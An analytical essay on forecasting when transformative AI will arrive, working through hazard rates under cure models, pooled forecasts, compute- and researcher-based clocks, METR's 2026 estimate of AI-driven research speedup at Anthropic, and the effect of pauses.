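h\*(t) = h(t) × w(t), where w(t) = (1 − π) S(t) / [π + (1 − π) S(t)]

The factor w(t) is the probability that AI will ever arrive, given that it hasn't by time t. It starts at 1 − π and falls as time passes without AI arriving, just as confidence that the letter was in the desk fell with each empty drawer.

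Suppose the example lognormal (50% within 10 years, 90% within 40) holds only if AI arrives at all, and π is 0.2:

| Years waited | Hazard per year if arrival is certain | Chance that AI ever arrives, if none so far | Hazard per year with π = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.081 | 75% | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 67% | 0.049 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 51% | 0.029 |
| 40 | 0.041 | 29% | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 6% | 0.0014 |

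Allowing for the chance that AI never arrives lowers the hazard by a quarter at year 5 and by 94% at year 100. The hazard peaks slightly earlier, at 4.2 years instead of 5.0. The overall median moves further, from 10 years to 14, because half of all futures is 62.5% of the futures in which AI arrives. After about 21 years without AI, the forecaster gives even odds that it will never arrive, and from then on her forecast has no median.

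Late in the forecast, S(t) is tiny and S\*(t) is close to π, which leaves

h\*(t) ≈ [(1 − π)/π] f(t)

If the probability of no arrival is π = 0.2, the late hazard is about four times the density conditional on arrival. Under a plain lognormal, the hazard falls by less than half whenever the wait doubles. With the never-probability added, it falls by more than three quarters between year 40 and year 80.

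The same thing happens to curves whose hazard would otherwise rise forever. Differentiating the logarithm of h\* gives

h\*′/h\* = h′/h − (1 − w) h

The second term is the rate at which the forecaster loses confidence that AI will ever arrive. The Weibull fitted to the AI Impacts answers about tasks has a median of 20 years, a 90% date of 50 years and k = 1.31. Without a never-probability, its hazard rises to just over 0.060 per year by year 50. If those dates assumed that AI would arrive, adding a never-probability of π = 0.2 makes the hazard peak at 0.030 around year 20 and fall to 0.017 by year 50. So a forecaster can believe that AI, if it is possible, becomes more likely every year, and still have a hazard that rises and then falls.

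### Cure models

Medical statisticians developed this formula, called a mixture cure model, around the middle of the twentieth century for cancer patients. Some patients relapse after treatment and others never do, so a graph of the share still free of relapse falls for some years and then levels off at the proportion cured. Statisticians can use the model to estimate that proportion separately from the speed of relapse among everyone else, which matters because one drug may cure more patients while another only delays relapse.

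If a treatment cures 40% of patients and leaves the rest with a constant relapse hazard of 0.5 per year, the hazard across the whole group starts at 0.30 per year. Five years later, each uncured patient's hazard is still 0.5, but the hazard among all patients who haven't relapsed has fallen to 0.055 because only about 11% of them are uncured.

The method works when doctors follow enough patients for long enough to see the plateau. If they stop while patients are still relapsing, a moderate cure rate with quick relapses and a low cure rate with slow ones can fit the data about equally well. Forecasters of transformative AI have only one case, so they will never see a plateau. The record since 1956 can change a forecaster's π, but she has to choose the initial value herself.

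A cured patient is also cured from the day treatment ends, but if π is the chance of a war or permanent ban at some later date, it is not yet settled whether AI will arrive. The formula still holds for someone who knows only that AI hasn't arrived, but a forecaster in 2050 would also know whether the war or ban had happened, and should use that information.

### Conditional and overall dates

In the table above, the 50% and 90% are chances given that AI arrives. If the example forecaster meant them as overall chances, π could not be 0.2, because a 90% chance of arrival within 40 years leaves only 10% for later arrival and no arrival combined.

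A π of 5% is compatible with the overall reading, but the curve needs refitting. Among futures with an arrival, 52.6% (0.50/0.95) must now have it within 10 years and 94.7% (0.90/0.95) within 40. The lognormal through those points has σ = 0.89 and a median of 9.4 years. The resulting overall hazard is slightly higher than the original at year 10, at 0.085 per year instead of 0.074. It is lower later, at 0.029 instead of 0.041 in year 40 and 0.002 instead of 0.023 in year 100.

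If the overall dates are held fixed, adding a chance that AI never arrives therefore barely changes the hazard over the next decade or two, but lowers the late hazard by a factor of ten. If the dates conditional on arrival are held fixed instead, it lowers the hazard throughout. Anyone adding this chance to someone else's forecast has to find out which kind of date the forecaster gave, and the published wording often makes the distinction easy to miss.

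### A panel's 80% by 2100

The clearest recent case is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs a monthly panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked the panel how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and if that happens, in what year.

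AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 that AGI has arrived. Given such agreement, the median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

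The heading over these results gives 2050 as the median but omits the condition stated in the text below it. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100, which puts the overall median around 2057. These figures are approximate, because the inputs are medians of many people's answers, and the product of two medians needn't equal the median of the individual products.

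| Period | Annual chance if none before, assuming AGI comes before 2100 | The same, with 20% left for later or never |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2039 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 2039 to 2050 | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| 2050 to 2065 | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| 2065 to 2100 | rises to certainty | 2.0% |

The middle column has the same fault as a loguniform with a firm end date, because its hazard becomes infinite as 2100 approaches. The right-hand column is the one to use for planning. Its hazard rises modestly until mid-century and then slips back.

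The 20% left in 2100 covers the chance that AGI never arrives, the chance that it arrives later, such as in 2130, and the chance that it already exists but half the panel still disputes it. You can calculate a hazard for this century without dividing up the 20%, because the hazard in 2060, for example, depends only on the density in 2060 and the total probability of no arrival by then. After 2100, the hazard depends on how the 20% is divided. If all of it is "never", the hazard drops to zero. If the hazard instead continues at 2.0% a year, AGI arrives by 2135 in half of the remaining cases.

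Few surveys ask directly whether AGI will never arrive. The news site Cybernews did when it polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and four of them (3.9%) said AGI can't be achieved, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). That figure is the share of researchers who ruled AGI out, not the probability that it never arrives. The other 99 may include many who would put π at 10% or 20% if asked, as two of Samotsvety's eight forecasters did.

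### Cutting the curve off at 60 years

Economists need a probability that AI never arrives because their models can't follow every possible arrival date into the far future. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to take over all human labor, with the households that are richest at that moment gaining control of the most AI labor. Each household therefore has a reason to save more before AI arrives. In the model, the extra value of owning capital is proportional to the hazard, the probability that AI arrives in the coming year if it hasn't already, so the hazard directly affects interest rates.

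Maresca's timeline distribution extends Davidson's beta-geometric distribution. In his version, transformative AI needs n breakthroughs instead of one, each month is a trial, and both n and the chance of success in each trial are uncertain. He chose the parameters to match forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, who researched timelines at Open Philanthropy, and by users of the forecasting site Metaculus. He then cut the distribution off at 60 years and moved the remaining probability to "never". Each year that transformative AI doesn't arrive, the households spread the probability they had given that year over the remaining possibilities, including "never".

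When AI labor goes to households in proportion to their wealth, the one-year interest rate in the first year is 9.85% with Cotra's probabilities and 16.34% with Metaculus's, compared with about 3% when wealth doesn't affect who gets AI labor. The Metaculus distribution puts more probability on the near future, and under it the one-year rate jumps in the first five years and then declines. Maresca admits that the savings behind these rates are extreme, at first around 80% of output.

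Applied to the example lognormal, Maresca's cutoff would move 4.9% of the probability to "never". The hazard would stay the same up to year 60 and then drop from 0.032 per year to zero. Discarding the 4.9% and scaling up the rest would be worse, though it may look like the more natural way to cut off a curve. It would nearly double the hazard at year 40, from 0.041 to 0.079, and send it to infinity at year 60. Maresca's cutoff distorts only decisions that depend on the far future, and his main results concern the first year.

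A forecast with a longer tail has more of its probability beyond the cutoff. The lognormal that matches Toby Ord's median and 90% date has 16% of its probability beyond 60 years. Treating that 16% as "never" is harmless in an economic model of the next decade, but it isn't an estimate of π. Maresca doesn't present it as one, and he notes that "never" in his model could also include a world where AGI exists but doesn't radically alter the economy.

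### Pooling forecasters who disagree

A forecast that includes some chance of AGI never arriving is the simplest case of a mixture, a weighted average of several distributions, and one of its components has a hazard of zero. The same method applies to a group of forecasters, where it matters a good deal because much of the width of a group forecast comes from disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the institute's panel, found that disagreement between experts and experts' own uncertainty each account for roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts. That figure covers all the panel's questions, and the split for AGI dates alone may be different.

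Suppose forecaster i has survival function Sᵢ(t) and hazard hᵢ(t), and gets weight pᵢ. The pooled survival function is the weighted average Σ pᵢSᵢ(t), and the pooled density is the weighted average of the densities. Since each density is hᵢSᵢ, their ratio is

h(t) = Σ vᵢ(t) hᵢ(t), where vᵢ(t) = pᵢSᵢ(t) / Σ pⱼSⱼ(t)

The pooled hazard is a weighted average of the individual hazards, and the weights change with time. A forecaster who expected AI soon has a small survival probability Sᵢ after a long wait, so her weight shrinks. This is Bayes's rule updating the probability that each forecaster is right, when the only evidence is that AI hasn't arrived.

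If two equally weighted forecasters assume constant hazards of 0.20 and 0.01 per year, their medians are 3.5 and 69 years away.

| Years waited | Weight of the 0.20 forecaster | Pooled hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.105 |
| 5 | 28% | 0.063 |
| 10 | 13% | 0.035 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.014 |
| 40 | 0.05% | 0.010 |

Each forecaster's hazard is constant, but the pooled hazard falls by two thirds in ten years and eventually approaches the slower forecaster's rate. Keeping the hazard fixed at the initial average of 0.105 would give a 65% chance of arrival within ten years, while the pooled chance is 48%.

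How fast does the hazard fall? Each weight changes at the rate vᵢ′ = vᵢ(h − hᵢ), growing if that forecaster's hazard is below the average and shrinking if it is above. Differentiating the pooled hazard and substituting this gives

h′(t) = Σ vᵢhᵢ′ − Σ vᵢ(hᵢ − h)²

The first sum is the average slope of the individual hazards and the second is their variance. For the two forecasters above, the slopes are zero and the initial variance is 0.095², so the pooled hazard initially falls by 0.9 percentage points a year. If instead the fast hazard rises by one point a year and the slow one by a tenth of a point, the average slope is 0.55 points. That is still less than 0.9, so the pooled hazard initially falls by 0.35 points a year even though both forecasters think the risk is growing.

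A falling hazard in a group forecast therefore doesn't have to reflect anyone's view of AI research. Readers should check how much the forecasters disagree before looking for reasons progress might slow down.

One person's forecast can also be a mixture. According to Playtech, 19.4% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll think current methods are enough for AGI, 52.4% think it needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 26.2% say current methods might be enough. Someone in the last group could reasonably assign a high hazard if current methods are enough and a low one if a breakthrough is needed. Her overall hazard would then fall over time, like the one in the table.

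In the same poll, the share of researchers answering "never" would grow as other answers are ruled out. The four who call AGI impossible are 5% of the researchers who don't think it already exists, a group that excludes 22.3% of the sample. Another 24.3% of the whole sample expect AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five. If five years pass and everyone agrees that AGI hasn't arrived, those four will be 11% of the researchers whose answers are still possible.

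These shifting weights, like every hazard calculated from a published forecast, are based on the assumption that there is no news except that AI hasn't arrived. In practice, every forecaster in the pool will publish new forecasts.

The starting weights are also somewhat suspect. The latest AI Impacts survey had a 10% response rate, and 1,580 respondents remained after the researchers removed people invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the researchers think people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey took its names. If those people expect AI sooner than academics do, the pooled hazard for the next few years is too low. The hazard late in the century would hardly change, since their forecasts would have little weight by then.

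### Averaging the curves or taking the median

The pooling described above takes the arithmetic mean of everyone's cumulative probabilities for each year. AI Impacts combined its respondents this way before Adamczewski's reanalysis, which used the median instead. He plotted both for six milestones, using the same fitted gamma curves. For every milestone, the median curve starts below the mean, later overtakes it, and is narrower.

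Three forecasters with constant hazards of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01 show why. Their curves never cross, so the median curve is always the middle forecaster's, with a constant hazard of 0.05. That curve reaches 20% after 4.5 years and 80% after 32. The mean curve reaches 20% after 2.9 years because of the forecaster with the highest hazard, but takes 60 years to reach 80% because of the one with the lowest. Its hazard falls from 0.087 at the start to 0.040 by year 10 and 0.017 by year 40.

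Adamczewski found much stronger disagreement of this kind. For the automation of all occupations, a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060, while a few high answers pulled up the mean. For 2080 and 2100, the answers split into one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. For 2500, most respondents were nearly certain that the milestone would have been reached, but a less certain minority held the mean well below the median.

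His published 20%, 50% and 80% dates can be turned into average annual chances, counted from 2023:

| Combined curve | Up to the 20% date | From the 20% to the 50% date | From the 50% to the 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2.8% (to 2031) | 2.9% (to 2047) | 1.4% (to 2110) |
| Occupations, mean | 0.8% (to 2051) | 0.8% (to 2110) | 0.1% (to 2843) |
| Both together, median | 0.9% (to 2048) | 1.9% (to 2073) | 3.0% (to 2103) |

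The mean curves' hazards stay level and then fall, while the median curve's hazard keeps rising. The occupations curve is almost exponential at first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published version of the 2023 survey, puts the curve's 10% date at 2037 and its median at 2116, which implies a hazard of about 0.75% a year both before and after 2037.

Besides using a different averaging method, the last row merges the two questions and uses interpolated curves. Merging can explain its 20% date of 2048, which lies between the dates for tasks (2031) and occupations (2051). It can't explain its 80% date of 2103, because the average of two curves always reaches 80% between their own 80% dates, here 2110 and 2843. Adamczewski found that the choice of curve family made almost no difference, so the late rise must come mostly from taking the median.

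That late rise may not be credible, because the median curve at each date follows whichever respondent is in the middle, and its hazard is that person's hazard. Respondents further out don't affect it, however slow their forecasts are. If fewer than half of a group believe that AI may never arrive, the median curve can still reach 100%, which erases the group's probability that AI never arrives. A mean curve keeps that probability, as the average of everyone's π. This is a strong reason to prefer the mean when estimating late hazards.

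Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median improves on the mean as "very low". He says he chose it only because it gives the same result whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. Averaging the years doesn't work because a few respondents entered enormous numbers. Among those asked how many years it would take for all occupations to have a 50% chance of being automatable, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000.

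He also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters recommend because it takes extreme views seriously. Averaging 1% and 10% gives 5.5% by the arithmetic mean and about 3.2% by the geometric mean of odds. If the 1% becomes 0.1%, the arithmetic mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. The geometric method fails on the survey data because a single answer of 0% or 100% fixes the result for the whole group. Capping the extreme answers avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. Adamczewski found that the arithmetic mean roughly matches the geometric mean when every probability below 10% counts as 10% and every one above 90% counts as 90%.

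He thinks that cap is too severe, because the survey asked people for their 10% and 90% dates. Counting a 99.9% chance of arrival as 90% multiplies that person's chance of no arrival by a hundred, from 0.1% to 10%, which gives the group a longer tail and a lower late hazard. Counting a 0.1% chance of arrival as 10% changes the tail much less, because it lowers the chance of no arrival only from 99.9% to 90%.

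## Why the hazard might rise or fall: compute, researchers and automated research

A forecaster who starts with dates gets a hazard that reflects only her beliefs about dates. If she instead derives the dates from whatever she thinks drives AI progress, such as computing power or the number of researchers, her hazard rises or falls because of the changes she expects in those drivers, and she can check those expectations against events.

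### Changing the clock

Suppose arrival depends on an input x, for example the computing power ("compute") that developers have used to train their largest system. Let G(x) be the probability that transformative AI needs more than x. If the input follows a known path x(t), AI is still missing at time t exactly when it needs more than x(t), so S(t) = G(x(t)). Taking minus the slope of the logarithm gives

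h(t) = hₓ(x(t)) × x′(t)

where hₓ = −G′/G is the hazard per unit of input. The hazard per year is the hazard per unit of input times the number of units added per year. In the same way, a driver with a fixed risk of a breakdown per kilometre doubles her risk per hour by driving twice as fast.

The hazard's path depends heavily on how compute is counted. If each extra calculation has the same chance of being enough for AGI, the hazard grows as fast as compute does. A hazard that starts at 1% a year and quadruples annually puts the median 3.3 years away and the 90% date 4.2 years away. If instead each tenfold increase in compute has the same chance, the same growth in compute keeps the hazard at 1% a year, and the median is 69 years away. In his report for Coefficient Giving, Davidson counts percentage increases, because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of effort that AGI requires.

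When compute grows at a steady percentage rate, its logarithm rises linearly over time. A lognormal distribution over the compute required then becomes a normal distribution over dates, and a loguniform distribution becomes a uniform one.

For example, a forecaster might think that transformative AI needs somewhere between the compute of today's largest training run and 100 million times as much, with each of the eight tenfold increases equally likely to be the one that reaches the required amount. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, each year covers 0.70 of a tenfold increase. Covering the whole range takes 11.4 years, and transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in that period. The last column below shows what happens if growth drops to 1.5-fold a year after year 4.

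| Years from now | Chance of arrival in the next year if growth stays 5-fold | The same if growth slows after year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 3.4% |
| 6 | 18.4% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 69% | 4.2% |
| 20 | (arrival already certain) | 7.4% |

If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, each year covers only 0.18 of a tenfold increase, so the hazard immediately falls to a quarter of its previous level. The median moves from 5.7 years to 10.8, and the 90% date from 10.3 years to 29. The forecast now has a long tail, even though the forecaster's view of how much compute AI needs hasn't changed.

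Real growth would slow more gradually. Under a loguniform, the proportional growth rate of the hazard is

h′/h = x″/x′ + h

The hazard therefore peaks when the yearly progress x′ is shrinking at a proportional rate equal to the hazard. At a hazard of 13.4%, this happens if yearly compute growth slows from 5-fold to about 4.1-fold over one year, so the hazard can peak while compute is still quadrupling every year.

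### Patel's argument for a peak this decade

Patel called AI timelines lognormal because he expects this kind of slowdown. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that AI progress over the previous decade had come from increasing the training compute of leading systems more than fourfold a year. He thinks this can't continue beyond 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and the share of GDP that can be spent on training. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy ones. "So the yearly probability of AGI craters," he concluded. In the Bankless interview *Dwarkesh Patel*, he said these limits would be reached by 2028, or 2030 at the latest.

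Growth at this speed has to end because spending cannot keep up indefinitely. Davidson expected the price of compute to fall 100-fold between 2020 and 2036, or about 1.33-fold a year. At that rate, 4-fold annual growth in compute requires spending to triple every year, which would turn a $1 billion training run into a $1 trillion one in just over six years. If spending then stopped growing, compute would grow only 1.33-fold a year, and any hazard driven by compute alone would fall by 79%.

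A lognormal falls too slowly to fit Patel's argument. Counted from June 2025, its hazard in mid-2036 would still be more than half its end-of-2030 level. The argument implies a curve with a sharp break, more like the last column of the table.

His dates fit such a break. In the same essay he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a human does. If the hazard was constant until the end of 2030 and then fell by 79%, a median in mid-2032 implies an 11% annual chance before the break and 2.4% after it. The cumulative probability would reach 75% around 2060. That matches his comment that, if AI came late, the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

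### Counting trials in researchers or compute

Davidson's report, published four years before Patel's essay, includes a similar fall in the hazard. In his beta-geometric rule, a trial does not have to be a calendar year.

For researchers, he defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years devoted to AI so far. He assumes that his calendar-year estimates would be right if AI research grew as fast as American research and development (R&D) as a whole, which averaged 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers suggests growth of about 11%, which gives roughly 2.5 times as many trials a year. This raises the central chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. The increase is smaller than 2.5-fold because the higher rate of trials also applies to the past, so the 64 years of failure to 2020 count as about 160 years.

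In Tom Davidson's compute-based model, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. He starts with what $1 would buy in 1956. By 2020 compute was 100 billion times cheaper and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3, so the largest amount used had grown tenfold nearly 18 times. His central case treats one doubling of researcher-years as worth five doublings of compute. It gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest run then costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Averaging this case with three models based on the compute used by brains and by evolution gives 15%.

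Events have overtaken the cautious scenario. At Patel's 4-fold a year, training runs would have reached the compute of a $100 million run at 2036 prices early in 2026, a decade ahead of schedule. They would reach the $100 billion level in 2031. Rerunning Davidson's formulas with 4-fold growth since 2020 gives these annual chances of AGI, given none before:

| What drives arrival | Autumn 2026 | Autumn 2030, compute still growing 4-fold | Autumn 2030, compute growth down to 1.33-fold |
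|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Researcher-years | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Compute, beta-geometric | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Compute, loguniform with 20% kept back | 3.2% | 3.7% | 0.8% |

The two compute models differ on the level of the hazard and on whether it rises before 2030, but in both it falls by 79% when compute growth slows. Data on compute growth can therefore help predict when the hazard will fall and how steeply. They are much less useful for estimating how high the hazard was before the fall, which depends on the forecaster's prior.

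The researcher clock would slow more gently than the compute clock, because it measures growth in total research to date, which keeps growing quickly for years after hiring slows. Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow at 11% a year until 2036 and 4% after that, and that spending on compute would level off at $1 billion. His central estimates of the chance of AGI are 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, an average hazard of 0.5% a year before 2036 and 0.2% a year afterwards. Some of that fall comes from slower growth in inputs and some from the usual learning from failure.

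The failure to build AGI so far is also more surprising under a fast clock. Davidson gave the calendar, researcher and compute clocks equal initial weight, and the absence of AGI by 2020 reduced the weight on the most aggressive versions of the last two. Starting the count in 2000 avoids most of this reduction. For the researcher clock, the later start raises his high-end estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 15% to 25%.

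### Kokotajlo's reply

In a reply beneath the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Kokotajlo questioned Patel's assumption that human researchers would have to find the algorithms after 2030. Both expected AI that could handle a small business's taxes around 2028. For AI that learns on the job, Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel. He expected AI to speed up work on algorithms, first by becoming a superhuman programmer and then, even more, by taking over AI research completely. He thought an advance that seemed due in 2032 would therefore arrive later in 2028.

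Six months later, Patel (2025) was still unconvinced. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he found it implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn could discover the algorithm for AGI, which people had sought for most of a century. He expected AGI "in the next decade or two". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also replied to the June essay, had already offered a possible answer to this objection. He thought AI would probably automate AI research completely before it matched the best humans at learning on the job, because it could make up for learning inefficiently by using far more data and compute.

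Algorithmic progress would offset part of a slowdown in compute growth if doubling the efficiency of algorithms brings AI as much closer as doubling compute does. Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis in which algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Combined with 4-fold annual growth in compute, that makes 0.84 orders of magnitude a year. If compute growth drops to 1.33-fold while algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the total falls to 0.36, and the hazard falls by 57% instead of the 79% implied by compute growth alone.

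To keep the hazard constant, algorithmic progress would have to triple. While compute was still growing 4-fold, that tripling would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. If algorithms were already improving 3-fold a year, the corresponding figure would be 1.4. So if AI makes overall progress more than about 1.5 times as fast, and the speedup lasts, the fall that Patel predicted needn't take the hazard below its historical level.

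### Whether the speedup feeds itself

Whether the speedup lasts depends on returns to research. Davidson uses a standard model from growth economics, in which the level of AI technology A rises at the rate

A′ = δ L A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past progress helps (if positive) or hinders (if negative) new work. He assumes that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The clock is then the growth rate g = A′/A. If researchers grow at a rate n, differentiating gives

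g′/g = n − (1 − φ) g

Davidson infers from the record of twentieth-century research that φ is below 1, in which case g settles at n/(1 − φ). A sudden doubling of research effort doubles the hazard immediately, but the boost fades. With φ = 0 and the number of researchers growing at 11% a year, half of it is gone after 3.7 years. A single burst of automation would therefore make the hazard peak and then decline.

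Automated research changes the equation because better AI also means more and better researchers. If L grows in proportion to A^λ, then n = λg and

g′/g = (λ + φ − 1) g

When λ + φ is above 1, each gain in AI brings the next one sooner, and the hazard keeps climbing until AI arrives. When the sum is below 1 and nothing else grows, the gains shrink. Kokotajlo's dates don't strictly require a sum above 1, since a large enough burst of progress could also get AI research to his milestone before it fades.

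Some economists doubt that the first case holds. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimated a model of AI improving itself and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also found that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, that faster progress would take exponentially more compute and money, and that progress had shown no sign yet of speeding up.

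### Measurements from inside Anthropic

In November METR published evidence against Naam's last point. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

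Taken at face value, a doubling is above the break-even of about 1.5, but the estimate depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. At 1.4, the slowdown in compute would probably still have the larger effect.

Several other caveats suggest a lower speedup. The benchmarks measure tasks with easily checked answers, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Much of the case also rests on data that outsiders can't see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once METR added Anthropic's internal models, and METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. On the other hand, thezvi reports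 that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and every figure METR emphasized is at least 1.3.

AI laboratories report rapid change in how their researchers work, but their measures are a poor guide to how fast models improve. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, up from under 1% in February. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the tenth of its researchers who use coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day to over $7,000 during the summer. Spending on agents is an input, and it could rise a lot while results improve only a little. Anthropic employees using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.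 The company's models were improving only twice as fast. METR treated the employees' answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual doesn't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

None of this shows that the process is self-sustaining. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that autonomous contributions play a smaller part, though METR saw signs that this part will grow. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Both versions of the equation predict one doubling of pace at the start of automation, so telling them apart would take several years of data or a good estimate of λ + φ.

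METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Infobae reports that the team's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and that it had little confidence in the conclusion. Even if METR is right, the 12 months end in late 2027, before the limits that Patel described. Those limits could also slow automated research, because automated researchers run on the same chips and need more of them to test their ideas. The break-even of one and a half is therefore probably too low.

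In the November essay, Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He changed his forecast mainly because AI had become extremely good at well-defined mathematical problems, which he thinks make up much of AI research. Researchers try many small changes and keep whatever makes training more efficient, without needing new theory.

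In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel repeats his complaint that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, but he no longer treats it as an obstacle to automating AI research. His earlier argument about compute still stands, but it now applies to a period that he thinks will probably begin after AI has arrived.

### Pauses

A deliberate slowdown would lower the hazard directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the leading companies to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi treats action by companies or governments as one of the main things that could lengthen timelines.

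If everyone stopped improving AI, x′ and the hazard would both be zero, however close AI was. When work resumed, the hazard would return to its level before the pause. In the compute example, a two-year halt at year 4 would leave the chance of arrival in the first year afterwards at 13.4%. A curve fitted to calendar dates would get this wrong because it would treat the halt as two years in which AI could have arrived but didn't. A Pareto curve would lower the hazard, and the uniform curve would raise it to 18.4%.

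The return could also be abrupt. If factories kept making chips during the halt, developers could catch up with the old trend within a year of resuming. Training compute would then grow as much in that year as it normally does in three, covering 2.1 of the 5.2 tenfold increases remaining, and the chance of arrival that year would be 40%. A pause that stops training but not chip production postpones much of the risk, so anyone who expects one should forecast a dip in the hazard rate followed by a spike.

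### The date and height of a peak

If compute alone drove progress, the hazard would peak when compute growth began to slow, probably between 2028 and 2030 and possibly a little earlier. Faster research points to a later peak. METR's findings suggest that progress has been speeding up since late 2025. A peak before 2028 would require a pause or a bottleneck that METR missed.

This evidence counts against curves whose hazard falls from the first day, but doesn't rule them out, since a long wait still suggests that the problem is hard. In the shifted Pareto fitted to the example forecast, the hazard falls by only 1.6% of its initial value in the first year, and even a 1.1-fold speedup in research would far outweigh that decline. The hazard of the lognormal fitted to the same forecast peaks in October 2031, which is more consistent with the evidence, but its slow decline afterwards doesn't allow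 for a sharp end to compute growth or a self-sustaining rise.

The evidence is much less informative about how high the hazard is. Measurements of pace give ratios, so if the hazard per unit of progress stays the same, a doubled pace doubles the annual chance, whether it was 0.5% or 10%. Even forecasters who follow the field closely disagree widely about the starting level. In November 2026, three weeks after METR published, Patel (2026) hosted Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Over the 2.1 years remaining, those are annual chances of 10% and at least 28%.

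Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If he expects the explosion no later than that, the annual chance he gives it averages at least 4% from 2029 to 2040. His two answers are consistent with a hazard that falls by more than half after 2028, but also with one that stays at 10% if he expects full automation to follow the explosion by about seven years.

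## Comparing the curves and checking the result

Seven of the curves described so far can pass through both points of the example forecast, 50% within 10 years and 90% within 40. The table gives their hazards in percent per year, with time counted from October 2026. The inverse Gaussian is the curve for progress towards a threshold.

| Curve | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
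| Lognormal | 3.9 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| Log-logistic | 4.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Inverse Gaussian | 0.9 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Weibull | 8.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
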